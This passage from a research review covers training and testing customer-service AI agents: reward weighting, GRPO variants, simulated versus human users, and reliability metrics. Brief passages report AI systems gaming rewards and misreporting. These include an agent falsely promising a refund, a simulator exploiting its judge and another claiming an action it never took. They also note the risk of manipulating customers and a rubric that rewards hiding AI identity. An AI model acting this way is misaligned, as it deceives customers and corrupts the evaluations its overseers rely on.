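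The fully trained agent was also tested with four models that hadn't simulated the user during training. Its coding score stayed between 54.7 and 58.1. Its low-effort score varied more, from 74.9% to 89.5%, as did its preference score, from 83.3% to 95.9%. The model that simulates the user also classifies the effort of each question, so a higher low-effort score may only reflect more lenient classification.

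In a harder test, the agent had to repair the code as well as find the right functions. During training, its success rate on 100 vague requests rose from 29% to about 36%, and the number of questions it asked per task rose from 0.1 to 1.8. On the original, precise requests, its success rate fell slightly, from 55.8% to about 53%. Training had apparently taught the agent to ask for missing information, which doesn't help when the request is already complete.

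Thirty-three people with programming experience also used the agent and gave it an average overall rating of 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the untrained model and 3.79 for GPT-5. The agent trained on task success alone wasn't part of this study, so the ratings can't show whether people noticed the benefit of the extra terms.

### How weights decide which conversation wins

Suppose an agent has two practice conversations with the same customer, who needs a new phone. In conversation A, it asks four questions and recommends a phone that suits the customer very well, for a fit score of 0.9. In conversation B, it asks one question and recommends an adequate phone, for a fit score of 0.5. Both conversations solve the problem, so both have a task score of 1. The reward is

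R = task + w × fit − c × questions,

where w is the weight on fit and c is the penalty for each question.

| w | c | Reward for A | Reward for B | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Neither |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 1.25 | 1.20 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 1.05 | 1.15 | B |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 1.50 | 1.40 | A |

A scores 0.4 higher on fit but takes three more questions, so training favours it only if w is more than 7.5 times c. The developer has to set this ratio by judging how many questions a customer would answer to get a better phone, because it can't be worked out from the conversations alone.

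GRPO's rescaling complicates the choice. If A and B are the only attempts in the group, a lead of 0.05 becomes +1 for A and −1 for B, just as if one had succeeded and the other had failed. Adding conversation C, in which the agent fails the task and has a fit score of 0.5, changes this. With w at 0.5 and no penalty for questions, the gap between A and B is only a fifth of the gap between B and C, so training mostly teaches the agent to avoid failure.

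*GDPO* (2026) proposes rescaling each term separately before adding them, so that the sum keeps different combinations of scores distinct. In the example with three conversations, this makes the gap between A and B half the gap between B and C, with w still at 0.5. But separate rescaling also magnifies trivial differences. Fit scores of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.50 would have the same rescaled values as 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, so an arbitrary difference in a judge's scores could count as much as a real one. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), on training caregiver agents, treats this magnification as useful for consistent signals that vary little, such as safety violations.

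Fixed weights may not keep rewards balanced throughout training. *SAW* (2026) describes a model trained with equal weights on correctness and format. The correctness reward soon levelled off while the format reward kept changing, so format influenced later training more than correctness did, despite the equal weights.

The practical benefit of rescaling each kind of reward separately is uncertain. Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL*, trained a sales agent with small rewards for the style of each reply and larger ones at the end for making a sale and obeying the rules. They argue that the large rewards drown out the small ones unless training rescales the two separately. When they removed this step, the share of simulated customers who agreed to buy barely changed, from 24.44% to 24.13%, and the compliance score fell from 66.7 to 64.1.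 But the agent repeated itself less, when it should have repeated itself more if the style rewards had been drowned out.

### Separating general quality from personal preference

People also differ in how generously they score, so a preference score of 0.6 might be excellent for one user and poor for another. *From Correctness to Preference* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a training method called PARPO, which compares each preference score with the same user's past scores.

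They first prove that choosing separately for each user is never worse on average than making one choice for everyone. Suppose half of an agent's users prefer a day of museums in Tokyo 90% of the time, and the other half prefer an anime-themed day 90% of the time. A single plan for everyone matches the user's preference 50% of the time, while a plan chosen for each user matches it 90%. The proof assumes that the agent knows what each user prefers, which is often the difficult part.

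PARPO calculates one score for general quality and another for personal preference. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the formulas are

A_base = (R_base − group average) / group spread,

A_pers = (R_pers − baseline) / s_u,

A_total = w_base × A_base + w_pers × A_pers.

The program uses the quality score as in ordinary GRPO. For the preference score, it keeps a running average m_u of the user's past scores and a measure s_u of their spread. The baseline is the higher of the current group's average and m_u − γ × s_u, where γ sets a margin.

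Suppose a user's past scores average 0.7 with a spread of 0.1, γ is 1, and two new attempts score 0.4 and 0.5. GRPO would reinforce the second attempt because it scored higher. PARPO sets the baseline at 0.6, so the attempts receive −2 and −1, and training discourages both.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on ETAPP, a simulated personal assistant with 16 invented users and tools for jobs such as email, scheduling and shopping. A language model rates procedure, personalisation and proactivity from 0 to 5 each, and the overall score is their sum divided by 15. The full system also includes a memory of useful skills and a trained model of users' preferences. The table compares versions of a 4-billion-parameter model that differ only in the reward or how training handles it.

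| Version | Overall | Personalisation | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.771 | 4.23 | 3.84 |
| No preference reward | 0.721 | 3.75 | 3.73 |
| No general-quality reward | 0.720 | 3.77 | 3.67 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 0.723 | 3.93 | 3.55 |
| Separate scores, no user history | 0.725 | 3.90 | 3.60 |

Removing either reward lowered scores by about the same amount. The personalisation rating fell almost as much without the general-quality reward as without the preference reward, so the two aims are less separate than they are in the formulas. An assistant that can't search a shop properly will also struggle to find something the user likes. Separating the scores was only slightly better than ordinary GRPO, and nearly all of PARPO's advantage came from the comparison with the user's own history.

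Fifteen experts also gave the full system the highest average rating on 20 tasks, without knowing which system had written each answer. They too judged on behalf of invented users.

For a harder version of ETAPP, Zhang and colleagues combined 200 instructions with the 16 users, shuffled the resulting 3,200 cases and set aside a tenth for testing. The test cases therefore involve the same users as the training cases, and almost certainly the same instructions paired with different users, so the results can't show how well the agent would serve someone new.

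### Keeping within a budget

A company can also set a limit for one aim instead of a weight. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, did this at Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, with a method called InteractCS-RL. Their agents handle complaints about late, cold or missing food. They can talk to the customer or issue a voucher, but cannot give refunds. The goal is to maximise the quality of service while issuing vouchers in no more than 30% of conversations:

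maximise J_R, subject to J_C ≤ δ,

where J_R is the average service reward, J_C is the share of conversations with a voucher, and δ is 0.30. Training turns this into a score for each turn:

A = Norm(R_O + R_P − λ × I).

R_O is the simulated customer's final satisfaction. R_P is a model judge's rating of the turn against several principles, such as asking for the facts before offering compensation. I is 1 if the agent issues a voucher and 0 otherwise, and λ is the penalty for issuing one. Norm is a rescaling like GRPO's.

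The program adjusts the penalty as training goes on:

new λ = λ + K_P × e + K_I × (sum of past e) + K_D × (change in e),

where e is the current voucher share minus 0.30 and the K terms are fixed settings. This works like a thermostat. If 40% of conversations end with a voucher, e is 0.10 and λ goes up. The sum of past errors corrects a small overspend that persists, and the last term responds to sudden changes. The program also keeps λ between zero and a maximum.

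Gao and colleagues compared several versions with a 7-billion-parameter model and a difficult mix of customers.

| Version | Satisfaction, from 1 to 5 | Conversations with a voucher |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.13 | 77.5% |
| No voucher penalty | 2.60 | 38.8% |
| Fixed voucher penalty | 2.52 | 24.6% |
| Self-adjusting penalty | 2.74 | 30.8% |

The fixed penalty made the agent give out too few vouchers, but a smaller one might have come closer to the target. Training without a penalty still halved the use of vouchers, probably because the model judge already marks down premature compensation. The agent trained this way gave out more vouchers than the one with the self-adjusting penalty, yet its customers were less satisfied. The difference in satisfaction was 0.14, not much larger than the variation of about 0.10 between repeated tests.

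The 14-billion-parameter agent did better. It scored 3.05 for satisfaction and gave vouchers in 27.5% of conversations, compared with 1.88 and 37.9% for its untrained version.

### The case for and against more terms

The main argument for adding terms to the reward is that an agent can score well on its task while neglecting other aims. Sun and colleagues' agents had almost the same coding score with and without the extra terms, so a developer who looked only at that score would have missed the decline in personalisation. Measuring the other aims would reveal such a decline, and rewarding them gives training a way to correct it.

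But someone has to choose the weights, and the right ones vary from person to person. Some researchers therefore adapt the weights to each user. He and Yang (2026), in *One Model for All*, train a single model that takes the user's priorities as an input, and report that it generalises to preferences it hasn't seen. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) learns a personal weighting of shared reward functions from a few examples of each user's choices. Both approaches still need good measures of the separate aims.

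Those measures often come from fallible judges. In one of Gao and colleagues' sample conversations, a customer demands a refund and refuses to send a photo of the food. The agent promises to "initiate the refund process immediately", which it can't do. The judge gave the agent 12 out of 12 for logic, although the scoring instructions penalise refund promises. The judge used in training caught a similar promise in another conversation, but if it misses enough false promises, training will make them more common.

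An agent can exploit any term added to the reward, and a company can misuse it. If the reward includes a preference for questions with jokes, the agent is rewarded for any joke, good or bad. Yang and colleagues warn that training an agent to sell could lead it to manipulate customers. Gao and colleagues' tests of communication quality give an agent up to 4 of 28 points for concealing that it is an AI, which may suit the company better than the customer.

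A single general signal avoids many of these choices. The belief-change reward, for example, includes small penalties for wasted turns but doesn't require designers to decide what a customer would like. It isn't specific to one company's budget or one list of preferences, so the skill it teaches might carry over to more kinds of work, which is a reason to test it. The leads that Auzina and colleagues found over StarPO don't show whether it works better than a reward that includes user preferences, because they trained neither agent with one.

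Another option is to build the preferences into the definition of success, as Ning and colleagues do in their phone test by requiring every personal detail to be right. An outcome reward based on this rule would cover such details without any weights, but an agent that got one detail wrong would earn zero, the same as one that did nothing. The rule also wouldn't work for open-ended advice.

### The missing comparison outside training

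None of these studies fairly compares the two approaches on tasks outside training. A fair test would train two copies of the same model on the same conversations, one with a reward for task success alone and the other with a reward that combines several terms, and then test both on the same new task.

Sun and colleagues trained the two agents this comparison needs, but their separate test of unseen preferences uses an agent that lacks only the preference term, not one rewarded for task success alone. For the full coding task, they report how much the agent with all three terms improved but give no matching result for task success alone. Zhang and colleagues trained and tested on the same users. In UserRL, Qian and colleagues varied the reward for early progress, which does not address whether to reward other aims.

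Gao and colleagues provide the best evidence that an agent trained for several aims can improve at other service work. They tested their food-delivery agents on τ²-Bench without training them on its tasks.

| 14-billion-parameter model | Retail | Airline | Phone company |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 44.7% | 16.0% | 17.5% |
| Imitation of service conversations | 43.9% | 20.0% | 20.2% |
| InteractCS-RL | 47.4% | 28.0% | 24.6% |

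The gains over imitation are only four or five tasks in each section, but the 7-billion-parameter model also improved in all three. Neither comparison shows that the extra terms caused the gains, since practice with simulated customers might have helped under a simpler reward too. Gao and colleagues had already trained a 7-billion-parameter agent with ordinary GRPO and feedback only on the outcome. Its satisfaction score on food-delivery complaints was 2.67, close to their full method's 2.74. Running that agent on τ²-Bench would be an easy first test. The results should list task success, fit, questions and cost separately, because a combined score would depend on the same choice of weights as the reward.

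## Simulated users compared with real people

Developers who train an agent with simulated customers usually test it with simulated customers too. Its scores are a good guide to how it would do with real people only if the simulated customers behave like real people. Two studies in 2026 checked this by giving the same customer-service tasks to language models and to human participants.

### Supplying the conversation and judging it

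A simulated user supplies the user's side of the conversation and may also judge how well the agent did. In the diagnosis test that Auzina and colleagues used, one model does both. In τ-bench, the simulated customer only talks, and a program judges the agent by checking the final database.

Simulated customers and simulated judges can both make test scores misleading. If a simulated customer gives a name, an order number and a preferred refund method in the first message, the agent doesn't have to ask for them, so an agent that asks poor questions can score as well as one that asks good ones. A simulated judge may accept a vague suggestion as a solution, or rate a stiff reply as pleasant. Even if τ-bench's program judged every final database correctly, its scores could still overstate how often the agent would succeed with people, because the simulated conversations may be unrealistic.

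### The same tasks with 451 people

Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They were aged 18 to 80, and 89% reported English as their main language. Participants read the customer's instructions for a τ-bench task, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and played that customer in a text chat with an agent based on GPT-5.2. They ended the chat when they thought the task was finished, then filled in a survey. Three separate groups each covered all 165 retail and airline tasks, for a total of 495 conversations.

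The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers in conversations with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with the easiest. It did worse with four models that other researchers had fine-tuned to imitate people, but Zhou and colleagues attributed this to those models' trouble with complicated instructions rather than to greater realism.

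The simulated customers were wordier and more polite than the human ones. The table shows the figures for GPT-4o.

| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contain a polite phrase | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| propose a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and zip code, the human participant typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". The participant wasn't sure which order it was when asked, and the conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote in full sentences, confirmed the item, the order and the refund method in one message, and finished in three turns. In an airline task, the agent opened the wrong booking. The participant repeated that it was the wrong booking, while GPT-4o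 apologised and told the agent to go ahead with a change to another one.

Zhou and colleagues combined their measures of behaviour, agent success and ratings into an index from 0 to 100. The three human groups scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. More capable models weren't reliably more humanlike. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, below the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B at 69.5.

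One part of the index needs explaining, because an overall success rate can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose an agent completes 80% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones with a simulated customer, but 60% of each with people. If there are equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, both averages are 60%, although the simulated result is wrong by 20 points for each kind. The calibration error catches this:

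error = Σ w_b × |s_b − h_b|,

where s_b and h_b are the success rates with simulated and human customers on tasks of difficulty b, and w_b is that difficulty's share of the data. In the example, the error is 20 points.

The error between the human groups was about 8 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched that figure, but its index was only 60.3 because it talked so differently from people. GPT-5.1 had a much higher index, 73.5, but an error of 17 points. A simulator can therefore reproduce how often an agent succeeds without reproducing how customers behave, and vice versa.

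The gap could be wider with real customers. The researchers kept only the human conversations in which GPT-5 judged that the participant had played the part well enough. This removed careless participants, but it may also have removed some who resembled the confusing customers a company has to serve. Participants paid to return an imaginary air purifier also have less reason to lose patience than customers who want their money back.

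### Ratings from people and from a model

GPT-5.1 filled in the same survey about the same conversations. It rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than the participants did on a three-point scale, and willingness to use the agent again 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale. But it rated task completion slightly lower. A developer who relied on these ratings would think that customers liked the agent far more than they did.

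τ-bench's program often disagreed with the participants too. They considered 70.6% of the conversations that it failed to be successful, and 33% of those that it passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. The program isn't necessarily wrong in these cases. A customer can't see the database, so someone whose refund has gone to the wrong card may leave satisfied. But participants also gave almost the same ratings for efficiency and smoothness whether the program had passed the agent or failed it, so a pass is poor evidence that the customer was happy.

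### Errors in both directions

Seshadri and colleagues compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They ran each retail task five times, with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then chose 18 tasks, three at each success rate from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points. Each participant received two harder and two easier tasks. They removed names and personality traits from the instructions so that people could write as they normally would.

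The agent's success rate on these 18 tasks was 50% with the simulated customer and 45.2% with participants in the United States. The calibration error was larger, at 15.1 points, because the simulated results were too low on some tasks and too high on others. The agent completed none of the hardest tasks with the simulated customer but 30.8% of them with people. On tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%, its success rate with people was 39.0%. In the groups from outside the United States, the simulated results were also too high on the easiest tasks.

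Some of the error at the extremes probably comes from how the researchers sorted the tasks. They counted a task among the hardest only if all five simulated attempts failed, and a few of those failures may have been bad luck. Similarly, some successes on the easiest tasks may have been good luck. Luck is a less likely explanation for the fall from 60% to 39.0%. GPT-4o averaged about 68% over all 115 retail tasks, so repeating the simulation would more probably have raised the 60% score than lowered it.

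The causes of failure also differed between conversations with simulated customers and those with human participants. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations from each group. With simulated customers, the agent alone caused 48.9% of the failures and the customer alone 40.0%. With human participants, the agent caused 24.5% and the customer 62.2%. An agent that checks whether it has understood the customer might therefore help people more than simulated tests suggest. But some of the human errors may come from role-playing, because a participant can misread a task sheet, whereas real customers usually know what they want to return.

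### Dialect, age and country

Seshadri and colleagues compared white speakers of Standard American English with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), all in the United States. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with Standard American English speakers and 39.4% with AAVE speakers. The difference remained statistically significant after allowing for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The simulated customer also represented AAVE speakers less accurately, with a calibration error of 20.3 points, compared with 11.7 for Standard American English speakers.

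| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, aged 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| Standard American English, aged 55+ | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| AAVE, aged 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| AAVE, aged 55+ | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The gap between the dialect groups was about 19 points among people aged 55 and over, but only 22 of the participants were older AAVE speakers. Differences in success between countries weren't statistically significant. Because each dialect group in the United States was also a racial group, the study can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups. The agent took a correct action with incorrect details in 39.0% of conversations with AAVE speakers, compared with 25.2% for the other group.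 A test with one simulated customer can't reveal such differences between users because it gives only a single score.

### Replacing one simulator with another

Recruiting people is expensive, so researchers often check a result by changing the model that simulates the user. Auzina and colleagues did this with Twenty Questions, where CIA kept most of its gain when two larger models replaced the one used in training.

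However, all three were language models following the same instructions, and the answer in the game is nearly always "yes" or "no", so they had little room to be curt, vague or impatient. A human player might answer "sort of", or get a fact wrong, such as whether a tomato is a fruit. Auzina and colleagues also changed the model only in the game, so their customer-service result still comes from one simulated customer, which contradicted itself about the make of its car.

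Different simulators can also share the same bias. In *MIMESIS*, by Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), three leading models played the τ-bench customer for a single agent, and its success rates were all between 82.4% and 84.4%. The choice of customer may still matter despite these similar results, because most general-purpose simulators in the other human comparison made the agent look better than it was with people. Simulators also don't always agree, and Seshadri and colleagues found a swing of nearly 9 points among four of them.

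An assistant can score higher after training, even with a simulator it wasn't trained on, without real people preferring it to the untrained version. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained a 3-billion-parameter assistant with a language model that played the user. A model judge scored the conversations from 0 to 100. The assistant's score rose from 68.5 to 88.5 with the simulator used in training, and from 60.9 to 72.9 with an unfamiliar simulator fine-tuned on messages from real users. But when people compared the trained assistant with the untrained one, they preferred it only 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. The simulated user isn't the only possible reason for the discrepancy, because the people were working on writing tasks and the judge may have been too generous.

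### Changing the simulator's instructions

The easiest fix to try is telling the simulator to act more like a person. Zhou and colleagues tested this on 50 tasks, instructing GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration after errors. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human rate of 11%, but expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human rate of 6%. The calibration error grew from 18 to 29 points, and the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

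Seshadri and colleagues made a smaller change. They told GPT-4o to use polite phrases at most once or twice in a conversation, and 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level. The instruction reduced the calibration error by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers and 6.2 for Indian participants, but increased it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. In another experiment, they gave the simulated customer a typical name and a city from one of the three countries outside the United States. This reduced the error by 7.9 points for India but increased it by 8.6 for Kenya.

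### Checking that simulators follow instructions

A simulator can also fail to follow the instructions for its part, which is a simpler task than resembling a person. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tests for this. For each of 375 tasks from the τ-bench family, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote several requirements based on the customer's instructions, 2,141 in all. For example, the customer may have to wait for the agent to ask before giving a phone number. A second model checked the requirements, and Claude Opus 4.8 then graded the conversations. A simulator passes a conversation only if it meets every requirement for that task.

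Seven models played the customer, always with GPT-5.5 as the agent. The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%, depending only on which model played the customer. The customer models' own pass rates ranged from 59.9% to 86.4%. In 24.4% of the conversations where the agent succeeded, the customer model had broken its instructions.

The most common fault was giving information too early. In one phone-company task, the customer opened with a name and phone number before the agent had asked for either. This fault lowered success by only about 4 points on average, whereas abandoning the customer's goal lowered it by about 52. But among successful conversations, the agent made about one fewer tool call and asked slightly fewer questions when the customer disclosed too much. This matters for training an agent to seek information, because the agent earns the same reward when it has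 less to find out.

Simulators can differ widely even when the agent's success rate is the same. On the phone-company tasks, the agent succeeded 94.7% of the time with both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1-mini as the customer, but Sonnet met all its requirements in 47.4% of those tasks and GPT-4.1-mini in 73.7%. In one conversation, a smaller model said it was turning off airplane mode on the simulated phone but never did, and the agent still passed.

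Jain and Sandhu found 54 phone-company conversations in which the simulated customer had failed to take a required action on the phone, but the grader had passed 23 of them on every requirement. Each simulator attempted each task only once. A simulator that follows its instructions perfectly can still be unrealistic, since real customers sometimes volunteer their phone number.

### Training simulators on human behaviour

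Phan and colleagues built MIMESIS, a simulated user with 9 billion parameters, by first training it to predict people's next messages in 21.2 million examples. They then trained it on 2,155 conversations in which people had recorded why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply. From these, the model learned to write such a thought before its own message. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to reward 13 kinds of awkward behaviour when it suited the situation, such as adding requirements halfway through, refusing to answer a question, or judging an answer by a standard the user never mentioned.

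On τ-bench, Phan and colleagues report a calibration error of 6.9 points for MIMESIS, compared with 18.8 for GPT-5.5 and 13.5 for Osim-8B, an earlier simulator trained on human conversations. On their overall index, MIMESIS scored 80.2, Osim-8B 80.4 and human groups 91.8. Without training in awkward behaviour, MIMESIS scored 73.9.

Phan and colleagues describe their agent as GPT-5.5 and give its success rate with people as 63.6%, but that is the rate Zhou and colleagues measured with GPT-5.2. If the simulated conversations used GPT-5.5, some of the extra success with ordinary simulators may come from a better agent rather than an easier customer. MIMESIS might then match the human rate only because it is harder to serve than a person.

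Phan and colleagues also trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model in the environments of UserRL, the project by Qian and colleagues that varied the reward for early progress. They used GPT-5.5 as the user for one copy and MIMESIS for the other, then tested both with nine other simulators. The agent trained with MIMESIS did better with all nine, averaging 29.5 compared with 26.1. This is good evidence that the skill didn't depend on one simulator, but it doesn't establish that the agent would do better with people, because all nine simulators were models.

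Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, made resemblance to a person the reward itself. Their method, Turing-RL, shows a judge two replies to the same message, one from a real user and one from the simulator, along with the user's earlier messages. The judge gives a score s from 1 to 7, with 7 meaning that the simulator's reply is much more likely to be the human one. The reward is

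r = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6.

A reply that the judge can't tell apart from the real one scores 4 and gets a reward of 0.5. The reward is capped at about 0.67 for any score of 5 or more, so the simulator gains nothing more by scoring higher for seeming more human than the person. Early versions without this cap learned to exploit the judge.

Wang and colleagues then asked 360 people to pick the real user's reply from pairs of this kind. Participants chose the simulator's reply 57% of the time for chats with AI assistants and 50% for Reddit discussions. A score of 50% means they couldn't tell the difference. A simulator trained to match the content of the real reply scored 50% for chats and 52% for Reddit, so the new reward helped with chat but not with Reddit.

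These people judged single replies, but a simulated customer also has to keep track of its goal and respond sensibly throughout a conversation. Wang and colleagues tested the chat-trained simulator on task-oriented conversations, where it again seemed more human than the alternatives. They didn't measure whether it pursued the customer's goal, so it could have sounded like a customer while losing track of which item to return.

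### Whether better simulators train better assistants

Suh and colleagues propose judging a simulator by the assistant it helps to train. They kept the starting model, the judges and the training method the same and changed only the simulated user. One simulated user was a 14-billion-parameter language model role-playing a user, and the other was the same model fine-tuned on real users' messages to ChatGPT models.

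For the test, 283 people wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Each saw replies from two assistants side by side for at least five turns, and the conversation continued from whichever reply they chose. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the untrained one 58.1% of the time, and to the one trained with the role-playing model 57.3% of the time. Both preferences were statistically significant. This is the most direct evidence that training with realistic simulated users produces assistants that people like better, though the improvement is modest.

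A separate test used 1,024 requests from real conversations, each with a checklist of what a good answer should contain.

| Simulated user in training | Checklist items met |
|---|---|
| None (untrained assistant) | 51.1% |
| Role-playing model | 53.6% |
| Role-playing model with real opening messages | 56.6% |
| Role-playing model with personalities | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuned on real users' messages | 61.5% |

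Increasing the fine-tuned simulator from 7 billion to 32 billion parameters significantly improved the assistant, from 60.7% to 64.8%, but making the role-playing model larger did not. Suh and colleagues suggest that a larger role-playing model writes more fluently without becoming more like a person, whereas a larger fine-tuned model learns more from the human messages.

It isn't clear how much of this would apply to customer service. The fine-tuned simulator helped most with creative writing and made no significant difference in mathematics or coding, where there is usually a right answer. Customer service tasks such as finding a worn engine mount or refunding the correct card also have right answers, but the agent has to get the necessary facts from the customer first. Suh and colleagues leave tests such as τ-bench to future work.

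### Where simulated users remain useful

Simulated users are still far cheaper than people. Jain and Sandhu estimate that an open-weight model with about 31 billion parameters could play the user in 64,000 training conversations for roughly $1,100. Zhou and colleagues argue that simulators are useful for fast, repeatable experiments and broad comparisons between models.

Comparing agents also requires less realism than measuring their absolute scores. If a simulated customer is so helpful that it raises two agents' success rates by 10 points each, the difference between them stays the same. The comparison is distorted when the customer helps one agent more than the other. In the study by Suh and colleagues, the role-playing simulator gave almost identical scores, 88.5 and 88.7, to two assistants that people could tell apart. The fine-tuned simulator gave them 72.9 and 82.5.

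The diagnosis test could have a similar weakness, because its simulated customer knows what is wrong, which favours an agent that quickly names one part after another, as CIA did. CIA's lead over StarPO might therefore shrink with customers who don't know. The two human comparisons on τ-bench can't show how common such changes are, because each tested only one agent with people.

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents widely, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks and reporting whether the ranking stays the same. This would be practical for CIA and StarPO. If CIA's 11-point lead in customer service held with people, about 320 conversations per agent would give an 80% chance of detecting it. At the pace of Seshadri and colleagues' participants, that is around 100 hours of conversation. Detecting a lead half as large would take four times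 as long.

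## From benchmark scores to reliable live service

### At least once or every time

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds (pass@k) and the chance that all k succeed (pass^k) are then

pass@k = average over tasks of [1 − (1 − p)^k],

pass^k = average over tasks of p^k.

The table compares three agents that all succeed 90% of the time on average.

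| Agent | Average | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 90% of the time on every task | 90% | Almost 100% | 43% |
| Always succeeds on half the tasks, and 80% of the time on the rest | 90% | Almost 100% | 58% |
| Always succeeds on 90% of tasks, never on the rest | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The 43% is 0.9^8. The 58% is the average of 100% for the easy half and about 17% (0.8^8) for the other half. An agent with a fixed set of tasks it can't do has the worst pass@8 and the best pass^8.

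Nobody knows p exactly, so Yao and colleagues estimate both measures by counting. If an agent succeeds in four of five attempts at a task, the attempts form ten different pairs, six of which contain two successes. The estimate of pass^2 is therefore 60%. Squaring the 80% success rate would give 64%, but this method overestimates pass^2 on average because chance variation in a small number of attempts inflates the square. The estimate of pass@2 is 100%, since every pair contains at least one success.

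The average is the right measure for a customer with one attempt, and both pass@k and pass^k equal it when k is 1. pass@k suits work where someone can check several attempts and keep a good one, such as code with automatic tests. It doesn't suit refunds, because a customer whose money went to the wrong card isn't helped if another attempt would have worked. pass^k suits a company that wants to know whether it can leave one kind of request to the agent every time. It doesn't measure the chance that eight customers with different problems will all get help, which is 43% for all three agents in the table if the requests arrive at random.

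Auzina and colleagues report averages and pass@k. CIA's widening lead in customer service is a pass@k result, so it doesn't show that CIA could solve more problems every time. For Twenty Questions, we can roughly check consistency by dividing the average success rate by the share of words guessed at least once, which gives the success rate on words the agent can guess at all. That rate is 53% or 54% for the 4B CIA agent, depending on which published results are right, and 41% for StarPO. CIA was therefore more consistent in the game, but still far from dependable.

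Most of the other transfer studies report only averages. Mehta and colleagues are an exception: they found that training on simulated customer support nearly doubled the share of outside tasks that agents completed in all three attempts.

### Repeated attempts at service tasks

In 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on average, and Yao and colleagues put its pass^8 (the chance of completing the same task in all eight attempts) at about 25%. If it had succeeded 61% of the time on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. It must therefore have completed some tasks almost every time and been inconsistent on many of the others.

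The best scores on the newer banking test and T1-Bench fell by a similar amount, roughly a third to a half, when every attempt had to succeed.

Training can change an agent's average score and its consistency by different amounts. Few training studies report both, but *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) charts pass^k for up to three attempts, and *CAST* (Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for four. Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues collected conversations on τ-bench's 500 retail training tasks and had a second model check each action for invented facts, broken company rules and wrong tools before the agent carried it out. They then trained small Qwen3 agents to imitate the successful conversations, including the reviews.

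In retail, the 4-billion-parameter agent trained this way succeeded 26.1% of the time and completed 16.5% of tasks on all four attempts. An agent of the same size that imitated successful conversations without reviews averaged slightly higher, at 27.6%. A developer who compared only averages would have chosen the second agent, even though it was less dependable, completing only 12.2% of tasks on all four attempts.

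Saeidi and colleagues also tested the agents on three kinds of service work not covered in their training. Each cell below gives the average success rate, then the share of tasks completed on all four attempts.

| Test | 4B, original | 4B, trained | 8B, original | 8B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail (used in training) | 7.2%, 6.1% | 26.1%, 16.5% | 14.1%, 5.2% | 30.0%, 14.8% |
| Airline | 32.5%, 24.0% | 19.0%, 12.0% | 13.5%, 8.0% | 9.5%, 6.0% |
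| Phone company | 25.0%, 11.1% | 26.4%, 16.7% | 31.9%, 5.6% | 30.6%, 11.1% |
| Remote medical care | 22.5%, 10.0% | 33.8%, 30.0% | 32.5%, 20.0% | 37.5%, 30.0% |

Consistency improved on the phone-company and medical tasks but got worse on the airline ones. The improvements amount to only a few tasks each, because there were just 18 phone-company tasks and 20 medical ones. The 8B agent's rise from 5.6% to 11.1% on the phone-company tasks means it went from one task to two, and the 4B agent gained four medical tasks.

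When the reviewer also checked the 8B agent's actions during the test, the number of phone-company tasks the agent completed on every attempt rose from two to five, and the number of airline tasks doubled. It did slightly worse on the medical tasks. So a reviewer can prevent some errors that training doesn't, but this requires running a second model.

### Consistency, rewording and confidence

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model had five attempts at 26 τ-bench airline tasks and 165 tasks from GAIA, which involves web research and work with files. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

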